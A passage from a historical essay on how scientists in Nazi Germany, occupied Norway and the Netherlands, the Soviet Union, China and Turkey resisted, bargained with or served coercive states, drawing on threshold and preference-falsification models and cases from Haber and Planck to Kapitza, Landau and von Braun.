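The chemist Fritz Haber was also exempt. He had invented the ammonia process that German munitions depended on in the First World War. When the government told him to dismiss the Jewish staff of his Berlin institute, he resigned, writing to the minister that he had always chosen colleagues for their ability and character, not for their grandmothers. JTA listed his resignation and Polanyi's among a long list of dismissals. Haber died in Switzerland in January 1934. The government gave his institute to a chemist willing to do military research.

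Neither resignation slowed the purge. The case of Eugen Mittwoch went better for a while. He was a Jewish scholar who directed Berlin University's institute of Semitic and Islamic studies. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, he lost his post under the 1933 law but persuaded a network of colleagues to argue for the value of his work. He was one of Europe's few experts on Ethiopian languages, and Mussolini, who wanted to colonise Ethiopia, may have supported him too. The government granted him an exemption.

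It lasted until the exemptions ended in December 1935. Mittwoch received a pension, unlike most dismissed Jewish scholars. He fled after the pogroms of November 1938 and died in London in 1942. His colleagues had won him more than two years by arguing that he was useful, without challenging the law.

### Kapitza and the Soviet bomb

Pyotr Kapitza's letters, published in Moscow in 1989, show how far a scientist whom the state valued could go in complaining to it. They do not support the claim, often made, that he refused to build Stalin's bomb.

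The Soviet authorities stopped Kapitza from returning to Cambridge in 1934, and he then had no laboratory for two years. He thought of leaving physics for physiology, but officials objected. They built him an institute in Moscow and bought the equipment from his Cambridge laboratory.

Kapitza used this position to protect a colleague. When the police arrested the theoretical physicist Lev Landau in April 1938, Kapitza wrote to Stalin the same day. He argued that losing Landau would harm Soviet science, and suggested that Landau's "nasty" character had made him enemies who might have denounced him. A year later Kapitza wrote to the premier, saying that he had new findings about liquid helium and needed Landau to explain them. The police released Landau after Kapitza vouched for his behaviour in writing, as the historian David Holloway recounts in The New York Review of Books.

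In August 1945 Stalin put Kapitza on the committee that ran the atomic bomb project under Lavrenti Beria, the longtime head of the secret police. Kapitza wrote to Stalin twice that autumn asking to leave. He complained that Beria held the conductor's baton but did not understand the score, and that the project was copying the Americans instead of looking for a cheaper and quicker method. He did not object to the bomb itself.

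Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, suspects that Kapitza's threats to resign were a bid for more power. Kapitza complained that he felt responsible for the whole project but had "no power to do things my way", and he wanted a single leader. He also seems to have aimed his criticisms partly at Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director.

Stalin let Kapitza leave the project in December. Beria then asked for permission to arrest him, and Stalin replied, "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him." A government commission condemned Kapitza's method of producing oxygen, and in August 1946 he lost his institute. He worked in a small laboratory at his country house and became director again only in 1955, after Stalin's death. The project continued under Kurchatov, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

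### Why one refusal rarely starts a movement

Levi thought fifty more protesters would have been enough. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled when that many people will act together. He assumed that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. The threshold depends on what the person stands to gain or lose. A professor with a secure pension might have a lower threshold than a colleague with young children.

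Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably call the first one radical and the second one peaceful.

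The same reasoning works for any group. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at most x, with thresholds also expressed as shares of the group. If a share r is acting now, F(r) will act in the next round, and growth stops once F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped distribution with an average threshold of 25 out of 100. Only about six people joined when the standard deviation was just under about 12.2, but nearly everyone joined when it was just over.

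If this is right, the number of people who refuse is a poor guide to how many wanted to. *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), by the economist Timur Kuran, explains why those who wanted to refuse but didn't are hard to see. People who fear the consequences of honesty may publicly support something they privately dislike, which Kuran calls preference falsification. Everyone sees only what others say in public, so opponents of a regime overestimate its support. A small event that reveals the truth can then set off a sudden revolt, which is how Kuran explained why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everybody.

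At Göttingen, Franck's critics went to the newspaper while his admirers stayed anonymous, so newspaper readers would have learned only about the critics. The Italian oath also hid what people thought, since convinced Fascists and miserable opponents signed the same words. Researchers deciding whether to sign an open letter, as some AI staff have had to, must also guess what their silent colleagues think.

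The weakness of both theories is that nobody can measure thresholds or hidden opinions beforehand, and afterwards a suitable set of thresholds can explain almost any outcome. The theories are more useful for asking what organisers did to make people confident that others would join them.

### The Norwegian teachers

In February 1942 Vidkun Quisling, who headed Norway's government under the German occupation, made every teacher a member of a new Nazi-led union. An underground group of teachers had prepared for something like this by circulating a list of four things teachers should refuse to do, including joining Quisling's party and bringing its propaganda into lessons.

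Sharp's *Tyranny Could Not Quell Them* tells the story largely through Haakon Holmboe, a participant who received the text of a refusal in a matchbox. Each teacher was to copy, sign and post it to the education department on 20 February. The organisers considered sending each district's letters together, so that everyone could see who else had written, but decided against it, so teachers had to trust that others would act. One nervous teacher in the mountains telephoned Holmboe to check before posting the letter, although the police were probably listening.

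Between 8,000 and 10,000 of Norway's 12,000 teachers wrote letters of protest. The Barents Observer's *70 years anniversary for teachers’ resistance* puts the figure at 12,000 out of 14,000. The government closed the schools for a month, claiming a fuel shortage, which helped spread the news. Parents then sent protests too. The Global Nonviolent Action Database says that 200,000 parents wrote, while Sharp gives tens of thousands and warns that there are no reliable figures.

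From 20 March the police arrested about 1,100 male teachers. At a camp near Lillehammer, guards kept 687 of them hungry and made them crawl through deep snow, but only 32 gave in. The Germans shipped about 650 to Kirkenes in the Arctic, where the teachers unloaded military supplies. One died at work and others suffered serious injuries. The teachers' families kept receiving roughly the usual salaries, partly because most teachers had been paying 2 per cent of their income into a resistance fund.

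The protest succeeded. The new union never really functioned, and in May Quisling shouted at the staff of one school, "You teachers have destroyed everything for me!" The last prisoners came home in November.

Accounts differ on what the teachers conceded. *Navigating troubled waters* (Hetland, Karcher and Simonsen, 2020) says that most of the deported teachers eventually signed a declaration that they had joined the union. Sharp says that only the sick, about 150 men, signed anything before going home. The Nelson Evening Mail's report *Allowed to Resume Work* (1942) also says that most were freed without declaring loyalty, probably because the German army feared unrest if the Allies invaded. In any case, Hetland and colleagues find that Quisling's party more or less gave up trying to make teachers spread its ideology.

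### Leiden and the Dutch doctors

In October 1940 almost all Dutch university staff filled in the forms that the German occupiers used to identify Jewish employees. Open protest came the next month, when the occupiers removed the Jewish professors. On 26 November Rudolph Cleveringa, dean of law at Leiden, gave a speech honouring his dismissed teacher and colleague Eduard Meijers. The students went on strike. The Germans closed the university and imprisoned Cleveringa for about eight months.

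The speech did not get Meijers his post back, and the Germans later deported him to Theresienstadt, which he survived. But the professors kept the Germans from carrying out their plan to turn Leiden into a National Socialist university. Most of them resigned in 1942, and normal teaching resumed only after the liberation.

Dutch doctors found a way to defy the German occupiers and keep working. In December 1941 the occupiers created a compulsory chamber of physicians, which would have put the profession under Nazi control. An underground network, Medisch Contact, organised the opposition. In March 1943 more than 6,000 doctors, the great majority, gave up their licences so the chamber would have no legal authority over them. They covered the word for "physician" on their doorplates and went on seeing patients. The Germans sent several hundred to a camp. The doctors eventually took back their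 titles, but the occupiers stopped seriously trying to enforce membership.

### Turkey's Academics for Peace

Signing in large numbers did not protect the Turkish scholars who backed a January 2016 petition condemning military operations and curfews in the Kurdish south-east. Academics for Peace, a network founded in 2012, published the petition with 1,128 signatures. The total rose to 2,212 after President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan denounced the signatories as traitors, so many people signed when the danger was already clear.

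Universities opened disciplinary cases against signatories, and about 400 lost their posts under the emergency decrees that followed the failed coup of July 2016. Prosecutors charged more than 800 with terrorist propaganda. Courts had sentenced about 200, mostly to suspended terms of fifteen months, by July 2019, when the Constitutional Court ruled that the convictions violated freedom of expression. The judges split eight to eight, and the court's president cast the deciding vote. Acquittals followed, but many of the dismissed scholars did not get their jobs back. The military operations had continued despite the petition.

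### What decided the outcome

The share of a profession that refused seems to have mattered more than the number of people. Turkey's signatories were about twice as numerous as the teachers arrested in Norway, but they made up only 1 or 2 per cent of the country's academics, so the government could dismiss hundreds of them and keep its universities open. Quisling could not have kept Norway's schools open after dismissing two-thirds of its teachers.

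Even a protest that nearly everyone joined could collapse if it stayed local. In December 1940 Christian Rynning-Tønnesen, the police chief of Kristiansand in Norway, resigned when the government told the police to work with Quisling's paramilitaries. Hetland and colleagues report that 61 of his 64 men followed him. The occupiers removed him, his men went back to work, and no other town's police did the same. This fits Granovetter's model, since one man's example moved almost everyone who could see it. But the simple model leaves out the state's removal of the person who started the protest.

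Acting quickly helped people who were already organised. The Norwegian teachers posted their letters about two weeks after the union law, but they had spent months preparing. Hetland and colleagues consider the first autumn and winter of the occupation crucial, because repression was still fairly mild and people could build networks. The police had no comparable network, and by January 1941 about 30 per cent of them had joined Quisling's party.

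People who were hard to replace had bargaining power, but they had to use it together to change a policy. Mittwoch's rare knowledge gained him time but didn't help anyone else. Italy's professors were hard to replace as a group, but nearly all of them signed the loyalty oath instead of using that power.

The effect of outside support is harder to separate from the effect of numbers, because support led more people to refuse. The Norwegian teachers' families received salaries, and parents and bishops backed the teachers, while the Church and the Communists advised the Italians to sign. Holmboe doubted that the teachers could have won if the Allies had not also been fighting Germany. He also did not know what the teachers would have done if the Germans had shot ten of them.

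The Germans may have held back partly because they cared little about Norwegian schools. Hetland and colleagues find that Josef Terboven, the German commissioner who held the real power in Norway, left the schools to Quisling's party because he considered them unimportant. The police mattered more to him and to the SS. In August 1943 the Germans arrested nearly 500 policemen, more than a tenth of the force, and later sent 271 of them to a concentration camp. The teachers and doctors who succeeded had refused to join Nazi organisations but offered to continue their ordinary work. Their refusal did not deprive the occupiers of anything they urgently needed for the war, whereas a strike at a weapons laboratory would have.

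## Accommodation: trading service for protection

Many scientists who stayed in a coercive state made themselves useful to it and asked for something in return. Vera Kempe, a psychologist who grew up in East Germany, calls this a "Faustian" bargain in *Scholarship Under Autocracy*. Scholars aligned themselves with the party early, hoping to protect their work, colleagues and students. Kempe suspects that Friedhart Klix, her doctoral supervisor in East Berlin, did this to keep psychology there empirical and fairly free of ideology.

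Scientists offered the state their expertise, and often their prestige and their silence about what it was doing to other people. In return the state might grant money, an exemption or a prisoner's release, but it seldom gave way on anything its rulers cared about more than science. Nobody wrote the terms down, and only the state could enforce them. Each concession by scientists tended to make the next easier, because they had more to lose each time and the colleagues most likely to object had often left. The bargain ended when a patron fell from power or the state stopped needing the work.

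### Max Planck

Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory, turned seventy-five in April 1933. He was president of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which ran Germany's leading research institutes outside the universities. Hachtmann (2007), in *Anpassung und Nonkonformität*, finds that Planck never sympathised with the Nazis. But he was a monarchist who hated the Weimar Republic and welcomed the change of government as a great national turning point. He told worried colleagues that the unpleasant side effects would soon pass. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Decent Man in an Indecent World*, when Einstein announced that he would not return to Germany, Planck wrote to tell him this was a mistake. In May he tried to talk Fritz Haber out of resigning.

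On 16 May 1933 Planck visited Hitler. In the famous account, published under Planck's name in 1947, he spoke up for Haber, distinguished valuable Jews from worthless ones, and warned that driving out the valuable ones would be self-mutilation. Hitler replied that a Jew was a Jew. Hachtmann doubts this version. Planck was very ill by 1947, so his wife Marga wrote the account, and the couple agreed to it only because a journal editor had threatened to circulate a distorted version.

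Evidence from 1933 suggests the meeting was friendlier. A week afterwards, Planck told the society's members that Hitler had assured him of his goodwill. In early June Werner Heisenberg, a younger founder of quantum mechanics, wrote that Hitler had promised Planck he would do nothing beyond the new civil service law to make science harder. Planck seems to have gone to the meeting at least as much to protect the society's independence as to help Haber, and to have left believing he had succeeded.

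Even the flattering version contains an ugly argument for giving up the "worthless" Jews to save the others. Planck acted similarly. He intervened behind the scenes for Jewish researchers of undisputed distinction, but did much less for unknown ones and readily dropped people who had been active Social Democrats.

In January 1935 Planck held a memorial for Haber, who had died a year earlier. The education minister, Bernhard Rust, did not dare ban it but forbade professors and civil servants to attend. Some of their wives went instead, along with foreign diplomats and journalists, according to the Max Planck Society's *Fritz Haber commemorated*. *The German Physical Society Under National Socialism* (Hoffmann and Walker, 2004) calls the memorial the high point of scientists' public dissent from Nazi policy. If so, their public dissent was very limited. Three days beforehand, Planck had told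 Rust that a Jewish director tended to bring in more Jewish staff and that this was intolerable. At the ceremony he praised Haber's service in the First World War, saying that Germany would have collapsed within three months without Haber's nitrogen process.

Planck believed in rearmament, and Hachtmann's documents are evidence that he did not offer military research in exchange for protection. In October 1932, before Hitler took office and with nobody pressing him, Planck told the interior ministry that all the society's institutes were ready to work on national defence. In late 1933 he proposed that the society and the defence ministry set up a joint committee to choose military projects. The new government badly wanted this help, and Planck asked for nothing in return.

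Planck became more critical of the regime from about 1935. In a lecture in March 1935, he said that everyone needed the same law, which Harnack House's *Max Planck* interprets as masked criticism. Hachtmann agrees, but cautions that the standard edition of the lectures does not mark what Planck or his editors added after 1945.

A lecture Planck gave in November 1941 is better evidence, because Nazi officials complained about it at the time. He said that the laws of nature were the same for all peoples and races. The office of Alfred Rosenberg, who oversaw the party's ideological training, sent a hostile commentary to the party newspaper, which found the commentary too harsh and too technical to print. Rosenberg's officials ruled out inviting Planck to speak at party events but did nothing else, and he repeated the lecture in Rome, Zagreb and Bern. His fame did not protect his son Erwin, whom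 the regime executed in January 1945 for his part in the conservative resistance.

The Kaiser Wilhelm Society's independence did not last either. After Planck left the presidency in 1937, the society adopted the Nazi "leadership principle" of command from above, according to Harnack House, its former meeting place in Berlin.

### The German Physical Society

The German Physical Society at first resisted, then gradually gave way. In 1933 Johannes Stark, a Nobel laureate and early supporter of Hitler, tried to take control of the society, the physics journals and university appointments. Stark was a leader of "Aryan physics", a movement that rejected relativity and much of modern theory as Jewish. At the society's meeting that September, Max von Laue compared the campaign against Einstein with the Church's persecution of Galileo. The society chose an industrial physicist over Stark as its next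 president. Laue later kept Stark out of the Prussian Academy of Sciences too, and nobody punished him for either act.

But the society's officers became used to asking what the government would tolerate. In 1937 they wanted to give their highest award, the Planck Medal, to Erwin Schrödinger, who had left Berlin in 1933. One member of the executive committee insisted that the ministry's silence was not enough and that he could vote yes only if it explicitly agreed, so they waited for its agreement. The following January, Heisenberg nominated Pascual Jordan for the next medal. He remarked that Jordan had contributed as much to quantum mechanics as Max Born, but that Born could not be given the medal "at the moment". Heisenberg did not need to explain that Born was a Jewish emigrant and Jordan an enthusiastic Nazi.

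After the pogroms of November 1938, the education ministry and a group of younger Nazi members pressed the society to remove its remaining Jewish members. Its president, the Dutch physicist Peter Debye, sent the German members a letter, signed "Heil Hitler!", saying that "given the compelling circumstances" Jews could no longer belong and calling on those who remained to resign.

The physicists' society had kept its Jewish members longer than the professional bodies of the mathematicians, chemists and engineers. Hoffmann and Walker attribute this to the government's priorities rather than to courage. They argue that in 1933 the government had purged the institutions it considered vital and could leave the society until later. By 1938 many Jewish and foreign members had already resigned, so fewer people were left who might have protested.

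### Heisenberg, the SS and the end of "Aryan physics"

In 1937 the weekly newspaper of the SS attacked Heisenberg as a "White Jew" who was "Jewish in spirit". He was not Jewish, but he taught relativity. Heisenberg appealed to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, whose mother knew Heisenberg's mother. Ludwig Prandtl, Germany's leading expert on aerodynamics, also wrote to Himmler. Prandtl said that some "non-Aryan" researchers were inferior and had peddled "Talmud-wares", and that fame had made Einstein insufferable as a person. But he argued that Einstein was a first-class physicist, and that science could not discard the laws Einstein had found without destroying everything built on them.

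In July 1938 Himmler told Heisenberg that he had stopped the attacks, and advised him to separate scientific results from the people who discovered them. Heisenberg could therefore go on teaching relativity if he was careful about praising Einstein. He had been the favourite for a chair in Munich, but it still went to an opponent of modern theoretical physics.

Physicists later said they had beaten Aryan physics by showing the government how useful real physics was. The dates only partly support this. Stark had made enemies among powerful Nazis and lost the presidency of Germany's main research fund by 1936, before the war made the military argument urgent. *German Professoriate under Nazism* (1985) records that the two sides debated in 1940, with an official of the Nazi lecturers' league as chair, and that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker defended Einstein's physics.

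The military argument became influential in 1942. Carl Ramsauer, by then president of the German Physical Society, addressed a long memorandum to the education minister but intended it for the armed forces and the armaments ministry. He warned that American physics had overtaken Germany's, partly because Germany was neglecting theory. Like Prandtl, he used the regime's language, calling the struggle against "the Jew Einstein" justified and complaining only that it had spread to all modern theory. When he published the memorandum after the war, he left out these words and its military connections without telling readers.

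The physicists won back the freedom to use relativity by accepting, at least on paper, what the regime said about the Jews who had helped create the theory.

### Why Soviet genetics fell and physics did not

Soviet geneticists also had something practical to offer. Nikolai Vavilov, with Lenin's backing, set out to improve the country's crops. When his former teacher William Bateson visited in 1925, Vavilov had 400 research stations and about 20,000 workers, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*. But Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who denied that genes existed, promised better harvests sooner. Stalin believed Lysenko, and Vavilov's work on crops did not protect him from prison.

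*President of Stalin's Academy* (Kojevnikov, 1996) describes how geneticists tried to recover after the war. The party was encouraging "creative disputes" among scientists, and the geneticists used this campaign to criticise Lysenko. By April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, the party official who supervised science, had joined them. Lysenko complained to Stalin, who took his side.

Lysenko then called a session of the agricultural academy for 31 July to 7 August 1948 and kept the preparations secret, so most of his critics were absent. His opening speech, which Stalin had edited, declared genetics anti-Soviet and a false biology, according to Offord's *Stamping Out Science, 1948*. The authorities prohibited genetics research, according to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019). Geneticists lost their posts and laboratories closed. Andrews notes that younger biologists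 who began to revive the field in the 1970s struggled to find role models, although the country had been a pioneer in genetics in the 1920s.

Nikolai Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist, was president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences from 1945 until his death in 1951. He praised whatever the party wanted praised and tried to avoid condemning anyone. Before the August session, he had supported a new genetics institute outside Lysenko's control. He sat through the session in silence and then publicly repented. Yet when the academy needed a new head of biology, he proposed the more neutral Aleksandr Oparin instead of Lysenko, the obvious candidate. He had put through the academy's decision confirming Kapitza's dismissal, but in 1950 he privately asked a colleague to give Kapitza a research post. He also found temporary work for Lev Polak, a physicist who had come to Moscow illegally after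 ten years in the camps.

Physics seemed likely to be next. Physicists at Moscow University resented the academy's better-placed physicists and saw Lysenko's victory as a chance to attack them. The ministry of higher education proposed a national conference for March 1949, and Sergei Vavilov also signed the proposal, apparently to ensure the academy had a voice. The organising committee held forty-one sessions and approved most of the speeches in advance, but the conference never took place. The committee's draft resolution accused Landau and the Leningrad physicist Abram Joffe of grovelling to the West, and Kapitza of "cosmopolitanism", a charge then aimed mostly at Jews. The resolution would have changed who held power in Soviet physics, though it would not have banned relativity or quantum mechanics.

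By most accounts the atomic bomb saved the physicists. In a post to a mailing list, Kowalski relays a story he heard from someone who had heard it from Igor Golovin, deputy director of Kurchatov's institute. In this story, Beria suggested purging relativity and quantum mechanics, Kurchatov replied that the bomb depended on both, and Beria told Stalin, who called off the conference. *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (Vizgin, 1999) argues more broadly that physicists used their weapons work to fend off ideological attacks throughout the 1940s and 1950s.

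Kojevnikov found no document that supports the story about Kurchatov. Party files show that on 9 April 1949 the Central Committee's secretariat accepted a short note from its head of propaganda. The note recommended postponing the conference, without a new date, because it was poorly prepared. Kojevnikov suspects a quiet intrigue, perhaps involving Sergei Vavilov, who was apparently in the room on other business. He adds that Kurchatov had not yet built a bomb and had less influence than the story implies.

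These objections weaken the anecdote more than they weaken the idea behind it. Beria could have given an order by telephone, and officials did not need Kurchatov to tell them that the country wanted a bomb. While the Soviet press was attacking physicists, Time magazine told its American readers that the state had previously left them alone because it wanted the bomb. But working on the bomb did not make a physicist untouchable, since the draft resolution named Landau, who was already doing calculations for the bomb. The bomb probably made officials more cautious about physics, but nobody has shown that it was the deciding factor.

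There is better evidence that the bomb protected individuals. Yuli Khariton, who led the bomb's design, kept colleagues from exile by saying that he needed them, according to The Independent. He gained this influence too late to save his father, who died in a labour camp.

### Landau's reasons

Landau took part in the nuclear programme partly to protect himself. The evidence is a secret KGB report of December 1957, based on informers and hidden microphones and translated into English in the Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017). In January 1953, the month the Soviet press began denouncing Jewish doctors as murderers, Landau told a friend that he would do only pure science if his papers did not record him as a Jew. He said the secret projects "give me some influence". He called himself "an educated slave". In 1952 he had resolved to do as little of this work as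 possible, but warned that anyone refusing it must do so very carefully.

After Stalin's death he withdrew from secret work. In 1955 he persuaded the officials in charge that he should not return to it. He politely agreed to discuss it occasionally, but told an informer that no such discussions would happen. By then the work that had protected him was making it harder to travel abroad, which he wanted to do, and the KGB linked his withdrawal to that wish.

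Landau did not know his remarks were being reported, so they are better evidence of his motives than a memoir would be. He may still have exaggerated his reluctance to friends. The same report says he performed his assigned tasks in good faith, so we cannot tell how much he held back.

### Shelter for the geneticists

Physicists and mathematicians used their better position to help biologists. Kempe recounts that the seminars that revived Soviet genetics in the 1950s met at institutes of mathematics and physics, and that some geneticists worked covertly in chemistry and radiology laboratories. Other geneticists disguised their research. In 1958 Dmitri Belyaev and Lyudmila Trut began breeding silver foxes for tameness to study the genetics of domestication. They told the authorities the project would increase fur production.

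On 11 October 1955 a large group of scientists sent the party leadership a 21-page memorandum attacking Lysenko's theories and his influence on farming. It became known as the "letter of three hundred", though 297 people signed it. Leading physicists supported it in a letter of their own. The scientists had waited until Stalin was dead, when signing such a letter was much less dangerous. The article *Letter of Three Hundred* on Kris Yotam's wiki credits the memorandum with contributing to Lysenko's resignation as president of the agricultural academy. But Nikita Khrushchev continued to support Lysenko, whose hold on biology ended only after Khrushchev fell in 1964, when genetics returned to Soviet teaching.

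### China's weapons scientists

During the Cultural Revolution, Chinese officials often could not protect scientists, whereas Soviet officials who wanted to protect a physicist usually could. From 1966 Mao encouraged students and workers to attack people in authority, and educated specialists were obvious targets. Premier Zhou Enlai tried to shield important people by putting them on protective lists, and Qian Xuesen, the American-trained leader of the missile programme, remained safe.

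Service did not protect every scientist in China. In June 1968 members of a political faction beat Yao Tongbin, an expert on missile materials, to death. Zhou Enlai then ordered protection for more of the key weapons specialists. That October Zhao Jiuzhang, a founder of the satellite programme, died by suicide after months of persecution. The government wanted missiles and satellites as much as Stalin had wanted a bomb, but it had let loose factions that it did not fully control and that had never agreed to protect scientists in return for their work.

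### What accommodation saved and what it cost

Historians still disagree about men like Planck. John Heilbron's biography, *The Dilemmas of an Upright Man* (1986), sympathetically portrays him as someone whose sense of duty and trust in institutions kept him at his post. The science writer Philip Ball is harsher about German academics in general, arguing in *Serving the Reich* that calling themselves apolitical allowed them to support militarism and oppose the Weimar Republic. The historian Herbert Mehrtens similarly argued that scientists' claim to purity let them serve the Nazi state without taking responsibility for it. Hoffmann and Walker add that after 1945 the leaders of German physics advertised their colleagues' acts of courage and omitted or played down their collaboration with the military.

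Accommodation did save people, as its defenders say. Khariton kept colleagues out of exile, and Kapitza got Landau out of prison by promising to vouch for him. It also gave institutions more time. But it rarely changed a policy the ruler cared about. Planck's visit to Hitler did not stop the dismissals, and Sergei Vavilov could not save genetics.

The critics are right that some scientists gave more than anyone demanded. Planck is the clearest case, because he began offering military research before the Nazis came to power. His reputation was also useful to the regime. In 1937, aged seventy-nine, he lectured in Estonia and Latvia on a tour that Hachtmann describes as quiet diplomacy for Germany, and the Estonian head of state received him.

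Nobody can show that Planck would have achieved more by resigning, as Haber did. But the hope of preserving German science cannot explain everything Planck did, because he kept protecting compromised colleagues after the regime fell. He certified that Ernst Telschow, the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's chief administrator from 1937, had fought for the freedom of research. Hachtmann says Planck knew this was untrue. Telschow kept his post in the renamed Max Planck Society until 1960.

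## Compliance and willing service

Most scientists in coercive states stayed, kept quiet and did what the state asked. Some offered things before the state requested them. These scientists explained themselves less often than emigrants and protesters did, so historians have mostly had to rely on party membership records, appointments and budgets.

### Who joined the Nazi Party

At Kiel, 81 professors belonged to the Nazi Party in 1933, 153 in 1937 and 173 in 1942, according to Kiel University's register of its professors. The numbers rose in steps partly because of the party's membership rules. Fearing that too many opportunists would join, the party stopped admitting members on 1 May 1933 and relaxed the ban only in 1937, so a professor who joined that year may have wanted to join much earlier. From 1939 academics had to belong to the party to become civil servants, and many junior researchers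 felt obliged to join.

Doctors joined the Nazi Party more readily than any other profession. About 45 per cent were members, according to DrBicuspid's *Maxillofacial surgery's dark past in Nazi Germany*. Gedenkstätte Steinhof's *nazi networks and eugenic networks* puts membership among Austrian doctors at 34.6 per cent for the party itself and 60.4 per cent when party organisations such as the SA are included.

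Party membership is also a poor measure of service. Hachtmann reports in his review of Grüttner's history of the universities that 53 per cent of those appointed to chairs in 1937 and 1938 were not members. Planck never joined, but he offered the state more military research than most members could have.

### The vacant chairs and the missing solidarity

At first the ministries filled vacant posts with reliable Nazis. From about 1936 they gave more weight to ability again, and sometimes overrode the party's objections to a candidate, because young academics were becoming scarce. A 1935 law lowered professors' retirement age from 68 to 65, but Grüttner and Kinas found that the education ministry usually let them stay on. In Berlin's law faculty it refused only one of five professors, Heinrich Triepel, whose wife it classed as half Jewish.

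The dismissals had created openings for people who had been waiting for them. In his 2022 article, Grüttner gives career interests as an important reason why dismissed academics got so little support from colleagues who kept their posts. The purge improved the prospects of younger academics, and he thinks it no coincidence that the regime found most of its academic supporters among them.

Ambition explains less about older professors, who already had chairs. Many of them had disliked the Weimar Republic and shared some of the new government's aims. Facing History & Ourselves' *Controlling the Universities* notes that most professors had backed conservative parties hostile to the republic, and that Jewish and left-wing scholars had struggled to find posts even before 1933. Grüttner and Kinas describe many of the dismissed as people the profession had long treated as outsiders. Colleagues who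 defended them would have been taking risks for people they had never fully accepted.

Scientists in Nazi Germany faced real risks. In April 1933 students dragged the Frankfurt physiologist Gustav Embden out of his institute and led him through the city wearing a sign that said he was a Jew. But fear of the Nazis cannot explain why only 106 of the 719 academics who had emigrated returned after 1945. Hachtmann attributes this partly to professors in West Germany who had no interest in calling them back.

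Few people in power saw the purge as a practical mistake while it was happening. Grüttner finds that leading politicians and academics did not recognise until the second half of the war how much the emigrants had strengthened Allied military research.

### Self-coordination at the Kaiser Wilhelm Society

The Nazis called their effort to bring institutions into line *Gleichschaltung*, or coordination. Historians call it *self-coordination* when an institution carried out the regime's wishes without waiting for orders. German universities voluntarily pledged allegiance within months of Hitler's appointment, according to T-invariant's *Serving a Criminal Regime* (2025). The Kaiser Wilhelm Society acted just as quickly.

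On 23 May 1933, a week after visiting Hitler, Planck told the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's annual meeting that nobody in Germany could now stand aside, "rifle at rest". He then read out the society's message to Hitler, according to a New York Times dispatch reprinted as *The scientific situation in Germany* (1933). The society dismissed 126 people, 104 of them scientists, according to the Max Planck Society's *Jewish scientists are dismissed from the Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes*. It did so under the civil service law, so the dismissals are weak evidence that it was eager to serve the regime.

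The society's military research is better evidence. Hachtmann, in *Die Kaiser-Wilhelm-Gesellschaft 1933 bis 1945*, describes how the society's institutes had worked on weapons since the mid-1920s, in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. Army officers in civilian clothes delivered the money. In December 1933 Theodor Vahlen, a Nazi official in the Prussian education ministry, accused the society of abandoning this work under pacifist influence. Planck replied indignantly that the society had always kept in touch with the defence ministry, with the greatest discretion, and no senior Nazi repeated the charge.

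At about the same time, Albert Vögler, a steel industrialist and the most influential member of the society's leadership, called for a scientific "general staff" to organise research for rearmament. The government largely adopted the idea more than three years later, in 1937, when it founded the Reich Research Council.

The society benefited from this. Its income grew two and a half times between 1936 and 1942, and its institutes increased from 29 in 1933 to 42 in 1943. *Eng mit dem NS-System verwoben* (Hachtmann 2008) describes the society as negotiating with itself in important talks with the state, because it had given seats on its governing bodies to the officials who controlled research money.

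Public enthusiasm for the regime mattered less than one might expect. Friedrich Glum, the society's managing director, praised Hitler in a newspaper in October 1933 and still lost his job in 1937. His successor, Ernst Telschow, said little about politics in public and got on far better with the regime. At the end of 1937 Ludwig Prandtl asked the society's administrators to help Otto Flachsbart, an engineer whom the technical university in Hanover had retired because his wife was Jewish. Telschow refused, writing that the state of affairs (*Sachlage*) made the case hopeless. Hachtmann argues that such language let officials treat persecution as an administrative fact about which they need not have an opinion.

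The society did not volunteer for everything. When it adopted the leader principle in 1937, it followed statutes the ministry had prepared, according to the Max Planck Society's *The KWS introduces the ‘Führerprinzip’*.

After the war, the leaders of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society remembered the years under Nazi rule as a struggle for survival. The biochemist Adolf Butenandt recalled Planck comparing the regime to a thunderstorm that knocks down a few trees and that nobody can stop by shouting. But Hachtmann (2004), in *Eine Erfolgsgeschichte*, finds that until well into the war the society's administrators and the heads of most of its institutes saw 1933 as the end of a long period of hardship.

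### The rocket engineers

The German army opened a rocket research centre at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, in 1937. Its technical director, Wernher von Braun, was twenty-five. He joined the Nazi Party that year and the SS in 1940, and said after the war that refusing to join the party would have meant giving up his life's work.

In April 1943 Arthur Rudolph, the chief engineer of the rocket factory at Peenemünde, visited an aircraft works that used concentration camp prisoners. He recommended that Peenemünde do the same, and the first prisoners arrived in June. After British bombers attacked the site in August, the regime moved production of the V-2 missile into tunnels in the Harz mountains. Prisoners from the Mittelbau-Dora camp enlarged the tunnels and slept in them for months.

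About 60,000 people passed through Mittelbau-Dora and its subcamps, and about 20,000 died. The historian Michael Neufeld attributes roughly half of these deaths to the V-2 programme. The missiles killed about 5,000 people, fewer than died producing them.

Von Braun visited the tunnels several times. In August 1944 he wrote to a production manager that he had gone to Buchenwald to look for skilled prisoners and had arranged their transfer. By then he could have claimed that he acted out of fear, because in March the Gestapo had arrested him and held him for about two weeks for saying that he cared more about spaceflight than weapons. Rudolph could not have made that claim about his recommendation, which came almost a year before von Braun's arrest.

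### The Institute for Anthropology

The Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Anthropology, Human Heredity and Eugenics, founded in Berlin in 1927, gave the Nazi regime scientific support for its racial policy. Its staff wrote reports on people's racial descent and trained SS doctors. In 1937 they helped identify children of German women and French colonial soldiers for sterilisation. The regime sterilised several hundred of these children, which was illegal even under its own sterilisation law.

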